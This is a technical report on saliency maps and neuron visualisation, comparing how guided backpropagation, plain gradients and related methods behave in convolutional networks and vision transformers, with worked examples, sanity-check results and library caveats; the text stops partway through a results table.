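# Guided backpropagation and neuron visualisation in vision transformers: what carries over from convolutional networks

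## Neurons in image networks, and what pictures of them showed in convolutional networks

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a photograph into one score for each category on a fixed list. The standard training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Between the pixels and the scores, the network computes intermediate numbers in successive layers. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the scores accurate. Engineers don't choose what the intermediate numbers represent, so any meaning they have is a by-product of training.

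To learn what the numbers represent, researchers have mostly made pictures. They pick one number, called a *neuron*, and either compute which pixels of a photograph increase it or generate an artificial image that makes it as large as possible. Then they name what they see in the result, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's face. The property of the image that a neuron responds to is called its *feature*.

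These methods were developed alongside convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision through the 2010s. Then Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that the transformer, a design from language processing, could match or beat the best convolutional networks if it was first trained on enough images (14 million to 300 million). The older methods, sometimes with changes, also produce pictures from vision transformers. Whether these pictures can be interpreted the same way depends on how the two designs differ.

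### A convolutional network

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a typical convolutional network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and its first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter moves across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the image matches the filter. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a *channel*.

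A ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts. A further step evens out contrast between channels, and the first layer's final output is 96 channels of 55 by 55 numbers. Four more convolutional layers perform similar operations on the channels below them, ending in 256 channels of 6 by 6. A few fully connected layers, in which every number depends on every number in the layer below, turn those into class scores.

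The design has two built-in properties that make pictures easier to read. First, it is local. A number in the first layer depends only on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and this patch grows only gradually with depth. Second, it uses the same filter at every position, so a channel stands for the same thing across the whole image. Researchers therefore usually treat a whole channel as one neuron with a value at each position.

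### A vision transformer

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a *patch token*. This vector also has 768 values, but the match is a coincidence of this model size. The network puts one extra vector, the *class token*, in front of the patch tokens. The class token does not correspond to any patch. The network then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because the tokens would otherwise contain no information about where in the image they came from.

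The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, and both have the same wrapping:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + FeedForward(LN(z′))

Here z is the set of 197 vectors. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each token's 768 values, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts every coordinate by learned amounts. The "z +" is a *skip connection*, which adds each step's output to its input instead of replacing it, so each token's vector of 768 values is a running sum from the first block to the last.

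Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads per block, which work in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each of the 197 tokens, divides by the square root of 64, and applies a softmax to the results. This produces attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output for the token is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its attention weight. A final matrix combines the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers.

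The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 values, applies the GELU nonlinearity to each, and narrows the result back to 768. GELU multiplies a number by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below it. Large positive inputs come out almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero. Between them the curve is smooth and dips to about −0.17. For a transformer, this report uses "neuron" to mean one of the 3,072 values after the GELU. The 12 blocks have 36,864 neurons in total, and each takes 197 values per image, one per token, much as a convolutional channel takes one value per position. After the last block, the network normalises the class token and computes the class scores from it.

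A neuron's values therefore have a grid-like layout in both designs, but the two grids are not equivalent, because in the transformer only the feed-forward step is local and identical across positions. Attention is global from the first block on, so by the second block a patch token may hold information from anywhere in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches.

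### Two kinds of picture

There are two ways to picture what a neuron responds to. A *saliency map* shows which pixels of a given photograph drive the neuron. One can also look for the images that drive the neuron hardest, either by generating an artificial image, which is called *activation maximisation*, or by selecting the *top-activating images* from a dataset.

The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Suppose that a class score S were a linear function of the image I, so that S(I) = w·I + b. The size of each weight in w would then show directly how much its pixel matters. A real network is far from linear, but close to a particular photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

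w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives all the derivatives at once. Each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. Replacing S with a neuron's value gives the map for that neuron instead of a class.

The plain gradient map needs no labels beyond those used to train the network, and it contains information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used it to seed an ordinary colour-based segmentation and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their error rate was 46.4 percent. The winner's was 29.9 percent, and their own entry from the year before had reached 50.0 percent. Both of those systems had been trained on marked object positions. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a pixel,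 which can differ a good deal from the effect of removing the pixel's content.

The gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus had just proposed the deconvnet, a different way of projecting a neuron's activity back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet matches the gradient computation except at the ReLUs, where it passes a signal only if the backward signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes a signal only where both the forward input and the backward signal are positive.

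For the other kind of picture, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and changed it by gradient steps to raise S(I) − λ‖I‖², the class score minus a penalty on extreme pixel values. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that gradient steps without any constraint produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but that no person can read. Their remedies include penalising fine detail, and shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. A second network, trained on photographs, can also generate the image. This gives the most realistic results but makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the generator.

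Artificial images and dataset images can mislead in different ways, so careful work uses both. Photographs that activate a neuron also contain things that don't cause the activation. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel in their fifth layer whose nine top-activating patches seemed to have little in common until the deconvnet projection highlighted the grass in the background. An artificial image contains only what the optimisation added to increase the neuron's activation, but it may show only one of many things that activate the neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes an InceptionV1 neuron whose artificial image has eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising for several images that differed from one another suggested fur texture instead. The dataset images supported this interpretation, and they included a spoon with the colour and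 texture of dog fur.

### From edges to object parts

Zeiler and Fergus arranged, layer by layer, the image patches that most strongly activated their network's channels, and found that the patterns grew more complex with depth. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours. Those in the third responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Those in the fourth responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

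They also tested this interpretation by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the activity of the strongest channel in the fifth layer. Activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that the projection had picked out. In one photograph, covering the face of a Pomeranian changed the top prediction to "tennis ball" as long as the ball remained in view. In another, the strongest channel responded to lettering on a car while the class score depended most on the wheel, which shows that a correct account of one neuron may not explain the network's decision.

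*Feature Visualization* repeated the survey with synthetic images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network better known as InceptionV1. Google Research's 2017 announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, gives the sequence as edges, textures, patterns and parts of objects. From 2020, a group at OpenAI went through the same network neuron by neuron in a series of articles called Circuits. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims that it labelled speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights between features form understandable algorithms, and the same features and algorithms arise in different networks.

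The last claim, universality, is the one that a new architecture tests. Olah and colleagues supported it with two kinds of feature, curves and boundaries between fine and coarse detail, which they had found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, all of which are convolutional. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that neurons in two networks can have correlated activations while responding to different things, such as fur in one and a dog's body in the other.

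### A curve detector and a mixed neuron

The best evidence for any single interpretation of what a neuron detects concerns the curve detectors of InceptionV1, especially neuron 379 in layer mixed3b, the main subject of *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). Activation maximisation reliably produces a curve at one orientation, even when the optimiser has to make its images varied. The photographs that excite the neuron most also contain such curves, but many of them show clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs could take it for a clock detector.

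To avoid bias, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a wrong orientation and images without a curve. The neuron's activations separated these categories well. The group also tested the neuron on drawn curves, varying their orientation and radius. The best of these raised its activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour or brightness made little difference. When the group rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the curve detector for the next orientation started. Olah and colleagues examined the weights and traced how the neuron combines smaller curve detectors of similar orientation from the layer below, placed along the arc. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial curve neurons, with weights set by hand, that approximate the learned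 ones over a range of radii and orientations.

This evidence is strong but not conclusive. The neuron fires in about 11 percent of cases, nearly always weakly. When each activation is weighted by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the neuron's total output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed, and pictures of what drove the neuron did show faint curves in many of those images. Their explanation is plausible, but they are using a visualisation to defend an interpretation that came from visualisations. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the neuron's response by several standard deviations.

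Neuron 55 in the later layer mixed4e, by contrast, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether a shared property might explain this and concluded that none does, because the synthetic images contain distinct whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to unrelated features in this way is called *polysemantic*. Such neurons are hard to label, and their connections are hard to interpret too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

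Their explanation is superposition. InceptionV1 has a fairly clean car detector in the layer mixed4c, but one layer later the car feature is spread across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. Sharing neurons between cars and dogs causes little confusion as long as the two seldom appear together.

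If that is right, features are directions in a layer's activations (weighted combinations of neurons), and a single neuron is only sometimes the right unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) examines the early layers with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. The curve detectors in mixed3b had left gaps at some orientations, and several of the learned directions respond to curves at those orientations. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responded to curves at two very different orientations into two directions, one for each orientation. A third direction still responded to both, but it shrank as Gorton enforced sparsity more strongly. The report is an early one, and Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic test.

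### Why a single neuron might mean anything

A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature could lie along any direction in that space, so we need to explain why so many lie near an axis, where a picture of one neuron can show them.

The usual explanation is the nonlinearity. Without one, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and passes the result to the next matrix, V. Replacing W by RW and V by VR⁻¹, where R is a rotation, would change the neurons but not the function the network computes, so the choice of axes would be arbitrary. A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, it turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the point is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Because the axes now affect what the layer computes, training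 can favour features that line up with them. GELU also acts on each coordinate separately, so the same argument applies to the 3,072 feed-forward neurons of a transformer block.

It does not cover the 768 values that a token carries along the skip connections. The blocks read from this vector and add to it through matrices, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the vector itself. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would therefore leave the network's output unchanged. Layer normalisation does not prevent this, because rotation does not affect division by the standard deviation once the mean has been subtracted, and the neighbouring matrices can absorb the layer's other operations. In theory, coordinate 300 of a token should mean no more than a random direction.

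Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed that the residual stream's coordinates behave differently from random directions in trained language models. According to Anthropic's summary, the paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates coordinate by coordinate, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding error. A later LessWrong post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, reports that the effect vanished in a small language model trained with plain gradient descent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their vision transformers with Adam, so the same may hold there. But unusual statistics would not make a coordinate interpretable, so the feed-forward neurons remain the better place to look.

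Even for convolutional networks, reports conflict on whether neurons are interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* cites one earlier group that found random directions just as meaningful as neurons and another that found neurons interpretable more often. The experience reported in the article falls between these findings, with random directions often looking interpretable, but less often than neurons.

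### Three questions for a transformer

Anyone who applies one of these methods to a vision transformer needs to check three things, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

1. Does the method still compute what it computed before? Guided backpropagation is a rule about ReLUs, for instance, and ViT-B/16 has none.
2. Do the features look alike? Edges, then curves, then object parts is a finding about convolutional networks, whose early layers can only work locally. A transformer's early layers have no such restriction.
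3. Does a person's reading of a picture predict what the neuron does? For the curve detector, Cammarata and colleagues could read an orientation off the synthetic image, draw new curves and watch the neuron respond as expected. They had planned a week for the curve family and spent months on it, and few neurons in either architecture have had that kind of attention.

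## Guided backpropagation in convolutional networks: the rule and the tests it failed

Guided backpropagation grew out of a problem with Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, which needs a record of where each maximum came from to carry a signal back through a max-pooling layer. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network that has no pooling layers and instead shrinks its grids by moving some filters two or more pixels at a time. This network had no positions to record, and the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues got sharp pictures by changing how the signal passes back through the ReLUs.

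### Three backward rules

Suppose a ReLU received the input y on the forward pass, and a signal R reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The three methods differ only in what they pass down to the layer below:

- Plain gradient: R if y > 0, otherwise 0.
- Deconvnet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

Everywhere else they multiply by the same weights. (GELU has no sharp cut-off at zero, so the rule has no exact equivalent there.)

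A network with two pixels, three hidden neurons and one output can show the difference. The pixels are 1 and 2. The hidden neurons have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), so their ReLUs receive 1, 2 and −1 and output 1, 2 and 0. The output weights are 1, −1 and 1, so the network's output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. In the backward pass, the three ReLUs receive the signals 1, −1 and 1.

| Method | Signal after the three ReLUs | Signal at the two pixels |
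|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, −1, 0 | (1, −1) |
| Deconvnet | 1, 0, 1 | (2, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |

The plain gradient drops the hidden neuron that was off and keeps the other two with their signs. It is correct for small changes. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.1. The deconvnet drops the neuron that pushes the output down and keeps the one that was off, so its result includes a pattern that this image does not contain. Guided backpropagation keeps only the neuron that was both on and pushing the output up.

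The guided signal at the second pixel is zero, although that pixel makes the output negative. Springenberg and colleagues intended this because they wanted to see what excites a neuron, and they describe the rule as blocking the signal from neurons that reduce its activation. However, the result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes, so a reader can't use it to predict how changing a pixel would affect the output.

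Their evidence for the method was visual. They replaced the strides in their trained network with max pooling, so that the deconvnet could use the positions of the maxima, and compared its pictures with those from guided backpropagation. They repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, which was trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation produced cleaner pictures in both networks.

### Why the pictures are sharp

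Guided backpropagation produces cleaner images than the plain gradient partly because it removes the negative signals at every ReLU. The plain gradient adds up positive and negative contributions from a huge number of paths through the network, so neighbouring pixels can have quite different totals, which looks like noise. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, explains that a pixel shows up only if some path connects it to the output through active neurons with positive derivatives all the way. Far more pixels are therefore exactly zero than in the plain gradient.

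That accounts for the clean background, but not for why the rest of the image looks so much like the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the resemblance in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by studying an untrained network.

Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Write yⱼ for the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ for the i-th filter, and Vᵢⱼ for the weight that connects filter i at patch j to the chosen class score. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. The guided signal that arrives at patch j is then

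gⱼ = Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼ, 0) · wᵢ · [1 if wᵢ·yⱼ > 0, otherwise 0]

With many filters, the sum is close to N times its average term. V and w are independent, so that average is a product of two averages. The average of max(V, 0) is c/√(2π), a positive constant. The other factor is the average of all random filters that respond to the patch, meaning those that point to the same side as yⱼ. Their components at right angles to yⱼ cancel out and their components along yⱼ don't, so the average points along yⱼ itself. Together,

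gⱼ ≈ N · (c²/2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

For each patch, the formula returns the patch itself, scaled to a standard length. If the original patches had similar lengths, adding the overlapping scaled patches in their places roughly reproduces the image away from the borders. The formula does not depend on which class was chosen.

The guided rule needs both of its conditions to recover the image. In the plain gradient, which lacks the condition on the backward signal, max(V, 0) becomes V, which averages to zero, so the picture is noise. In the deconvnet, which lacks the condition on the forward input, the filters average to zero if the network has no pooling, and the picture is again noise. Max pooling mostly selects neurons that were active, which approximately restores the missing condition, and Nie and colleagues show that the deconvnet then also recovers the image. This fits the trouble Springenberg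 and colleagues had with the deconvnet in networks without pooling.

The filters also have to be small, because the number needed for a good copy grows in proportion to the number of values in each filter. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand filters. In a fully connected layer, each "filter" covers the whole image, so the number needed is impractically large. In their test on a photograph of a tabby cat, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognisable guided picture, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons gave noise. Even on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

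### From random to trained networks

Nie and colleagues argue that in deeper random networks, the signal reaching the first layer still behaves like independent zero-mean noise, so the same averaging applies. Their argument requires further approximations, but guided backpropagation through a random VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers, did reproduce the photograph in fine detail.

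The theory is looser for trained networks, whose weights aren't random. Trained filters respond to some patches and not to others, so patches without edges, for example, tend to drop out early, leaving a partial copy of the image. To explain why the class still makes little difference, Nie and colleagues look at the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16. They plot the incoming weights of two randomly chosen neurons, find two very similar bell curves, and infer that the guided picture is nearly the same for every neuron in the layer. Any positive mixture of these pictures would then also be nearly the same, whichever class sets the proportions. The evidence for this is weak, because two neurons are a small sample from a layer of thousands, and neurons with the same distribution of weights can still give their largest weights to quite different inputs.

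The experiments are more convincing than this step of the theory. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. In both a randomly initialised and a trained VGG-16, the distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed markedly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

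In a third experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided picture. Adding the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference. In a fully trained network, randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the picture, while randomising only a late one left it clean. So the picture does depend on what the network has learned, but mostly in its earlier layers.

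### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the same suspicion into a test for any saliency method. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed, which they did in two ways.

The weight test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, block by block from the output down, until no trained weights were left. A variant randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. The main network was Inception v3, randomised in 17 steps, and the others were small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

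In the label test, a new network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network has learned no real relation between images and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

To compare two maps they used four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the pixel values, which checks whether the two maps order the pixels in the same way.
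- The same correlation after dropping the signs, so that strongly negative pixels count as important too.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares averages, variances and covariance within small windows.
- The correlation between histograms of local edge directions.

A gradient map compared with Gaussian noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four, so a high score does indicate real similarity.

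They also tested Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient of a class score over each channel of the last convolutional layer, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the resulting coarse heat map by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM showed "no change regardless of model degradation". For an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from bone X-rays, the guided picture from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced with completely random weights.

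The label test gave a less clear result. The guided maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit and would have looked plausible to a viewer. In the weight test on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed as high as those of guided backpropagation, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the measure.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes of brightness without a trained network. To explain the resemblance, they use a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. This pattern is constant in a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. Nie and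 colleagues had also compared guided pictures with edge detection, but noticed that a trained network removes some of the background edges, which an edge detector cannot do.

### Objections to the tests

The main reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. On three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers blurred the 30 highest-rated regions in each map, one after another, and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient on this test, although it did much worse when they randomised the weights.

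They offer two explanations. One concerns noise. The SSIM score contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the score is close to its minimum. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore pass the weight test with an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy to begin with, so some of the change that Adebayo and colleagues counted in the gradient's favour may be noise.

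The other explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. When a trained layer feeds into a random one, large activations still tend to dominate the output, because random weights rarely favour the small ones enough to make up the difference. Binder and colleagues calculate that if there are equally many large and small activations, each large one is at least ten times each small one, and the large ones add up to a positive contribution, the small ones have at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more. A faithful map should then keep highlighting the same regions. Skip connections strengthen the effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a convolutional network with skip connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones because most of the signal bypassed the randomised layer.

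Binder and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because several of them developed layer-wise relevance propagation, a rival method that divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer and also does badly in the weight test. But their argument about noise doesn't depend on who makes it, and noise already scored zero in the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues.

The argument about preserved activations is weaker for guided backpropagation. It applies only while some trained layers remain below the random ones, but the guided picture of the X-ray was still the same after every layer had been randomised. By then only the input image was preserved, and according to the theory of Nie and colleagues, the method returns that image.

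The good result in the blurring test is compatible with this too. ImageNet photographs usually have one main subject, so a map that marks the most prominent structures will often cover whatever the prediction depends on, even if the map would look the same for any other class. Binder and colleagues concede that the blurring test also has limits, since it feeds the network unnatural images and its results depend on how the images are altered.

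Other critics have questioned how the original tests were set up. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly reversed the result for integrated gradients by keeping the signs of the map. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Adebayo and colleagues had already found that the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately, while the bird in the test photograph was still visible in the map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods fail because of the task chosen for the test, not because they ignore the weights.

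Later work, including *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, has revisited the tests, and researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, randomising the layers from deepest to shallowest, and reports that the maps changed greatly once every block was random.

### How much of the verdict stands

Ranking methods by how much their maps change is not valid, because noise gets the best score. Binder and colleagues do accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomising the weights affects the map at all.

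"No change" was somewhat too strong for guided backpropagation, since Nie and colleagues could see the effect of the early convolutional layers. The more important criticism is that the picture barely depends on the class. Nie and colleagues showed this without relying on the randomisation tests, by comparing pictures for different classes in an intact, trained network. A guided picture of a class score is therefore poor evidence of why the network chose that class.

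Pictures of single neurons, which Springenberg and colleagues mainly wanted, are a different case. Nie and colleagues' experiments all start from class scores, and their argument for trained networks relies on a fully connected layer mixing many similar pictures. This mixing doesn't happen when the signal starts at a channel in the middle of the network. Zeiler and Fergus's grass channel suggests that pictures of single neurons can be selective, since a plain copy of the image would not have singled out the background. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite 2016 work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, which found that some methods in this family distinguish poorly between neurons.

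The usual way of presenting these pictures can also mislead. Springenberg and colleagues showed, for each channel, guided pictures of the ten image patches that activated it most. If all ten patches contain a dog's face, a method that merely redraws its input will produce ten dogs' faces, and the row will look like a successful explanation even though the resemblance comes from how the patches were selected. A simple check is to draw the guided picture of the same patch for several other neurons in the same layer. If the pictures look alike, they add no information about the neuron beyond what was already visible in the top-activating patches.

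## Guided backpropagation and plain gradients in a vision transformer

A plain gradient map means the same thing in a vision transformer as in a convolutional network. Every step from the pixels to the class score is differentiable, so one backward pass still shows how a very small change to each pixel would affect the score. Guided backpropagation is harder to apply because its rule is based on the behavior of ReLUs, and ViT-B/16 uses GELUs instead.

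### Clipping at a GELU

A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. On the backward pass, the network multiplies the incoming signal by this slope, and guided backpropagation also sets negative signals to zero. These two operations can be done in either order because multiplying by 0 or 1 never flips a signal's sign.

GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope is therefore Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. This slope is negative when x is below about −0.75. Multiplying by a negative slope flips the signal's sign, so clipping the signal before the multiplication gives a different result from clipping it afterwards.

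The small network from the previous section shows the difference. Its pixels are 1 and 2, its hidden neurons receive 1, 2 and −1, and its output weights are 1, −1 and 1. If GELUs replace the ReLUs, the slopes at the three hidden neurons are 1.083, 1.085 and −0.083.

| Rule | Signal after the three GELUs | Signal at the two pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.083, −1.085, −0.083 | (1.00, −1.00) |
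| Clip, then multiply by the slope | 1.083, 0, −0.083 | (1.00, 0.08) |
| Multiply by the slope, then clip | 1.083, 0, 0 | (1.08, 0) |
| Pass the signal unchanged if it and the input are positive | 1, 0, 0 | (1.00, 0) |

With ReLUs, all three clipping rules are the same as ordinary guided backpropagation. With GELUs, clipping first gives the second pixel a small positive value, although raising that pixel lowers the output. Clipping last avoids this in this example, but if the third output weight were −1, multiplying the negative signal by the negative slope would give a positive signal, so the rule would pass a signal from a neuron with a negative output weight. The third rule doesn't use the slope, and it blocks a neuron with an input of −0.5, where the slope is still 0.13.

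The negative slopes are small, never below −0.13, so the choice makes little difference in one layer. But clipping depends only on a signal's sign, so across 12 feed-forward layers, even a small signal of the wrong sign can determine whether a later layer passes or blocks a path.

### Attention, normalisation and skip connections

The guided rule is not useful for the other nonlinear steps. In a softmax, raising one score increases its attention weight and reduces all the others, because the weights must sum to one. The derivatives therefore always include both signs, and clipping the negative ones would remove the competition between patches that the softmax is meant to compute. Layer normalisation is similar because subtracting the mean makes every coordinate depend negatively on the others. Anyone who applies guided backpropagation to a transformer must use the plain gradient for these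 steps or invent a new rule.

Skip connections weaken the method further, because a backward signal can travel from the class score to the pixels through attention steps and skip connections alone, bypassing every GELU. A convolutional ResNet also has skip connections, but it applies a ReLU after each addition, so guided backpropagation clips the signal there too. Guided pictures of convolutional networks have clean backgrounds because the method clips the signal at every layer. Clipping only at a transformer's GELUs should therefore give a noisier picture, whichever of the three rules is used.

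### What the software computes

Researchers usually run guided backpropagation from a library, which may return the plain gradient instead. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, attaches the clipping step of guided backpropagation only to ReLU modules. If the network has only GELUs, Captum returns the plain gradient without an error. It also displays its notice about setting hooks on ReLU activations before it checks for any, so the user sees the same message whether or not the network has ReLUs.

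Captum's documentation warns that the clipping step also misses a ReLU written as a function call instead of a module, and its documentation for guided Grad-CAM repeats the warning. A second library, SignXAI, has the same restriction, because the function in TimeXAI Group's *Source code for signxai.torch_signxai.methods_impl.guided* replaces only ReLU modules.

If the libraries were extended to GELUs, they could still give different results. Captum clips the signal after multiplying it by the slope, while SignXAI passes the signal where both the input and the signal are positive. These rules agree on any ReLU network, but in the example above they would give (1.08, 0) and (1.00, 0).

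A published "guided" map of a vision transformer may therefore just be a plain gradient map. Anyone with the code can check by computing the plain gradient for the same image. If every value matches, no clipping took place.

### The Weighting Game

This matters for one of the few direct comparisons between architectures. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, measured how much of a saliency map falls on the object it is supposed to explain. They used photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects. For each class in a photograph, they joined the outlines of all its objects into one mask, widened the mask slightly because an object's edge can matter too, and computed

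accuracy = (sum of the map inside the mask) / (sum of the whole map)

They then averaged over every combination of class and image in the validation set.

The four networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Raatikainen and Rahtu retrained only the last layer of each to recognise the COCO classes, several of which can appear in one photograph. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional. The two transformers are ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and Swin-T, which computes attention within small windows of the image.

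| Share of the map on the object (%) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 24.5 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| Layer-CAM | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 22.5 |

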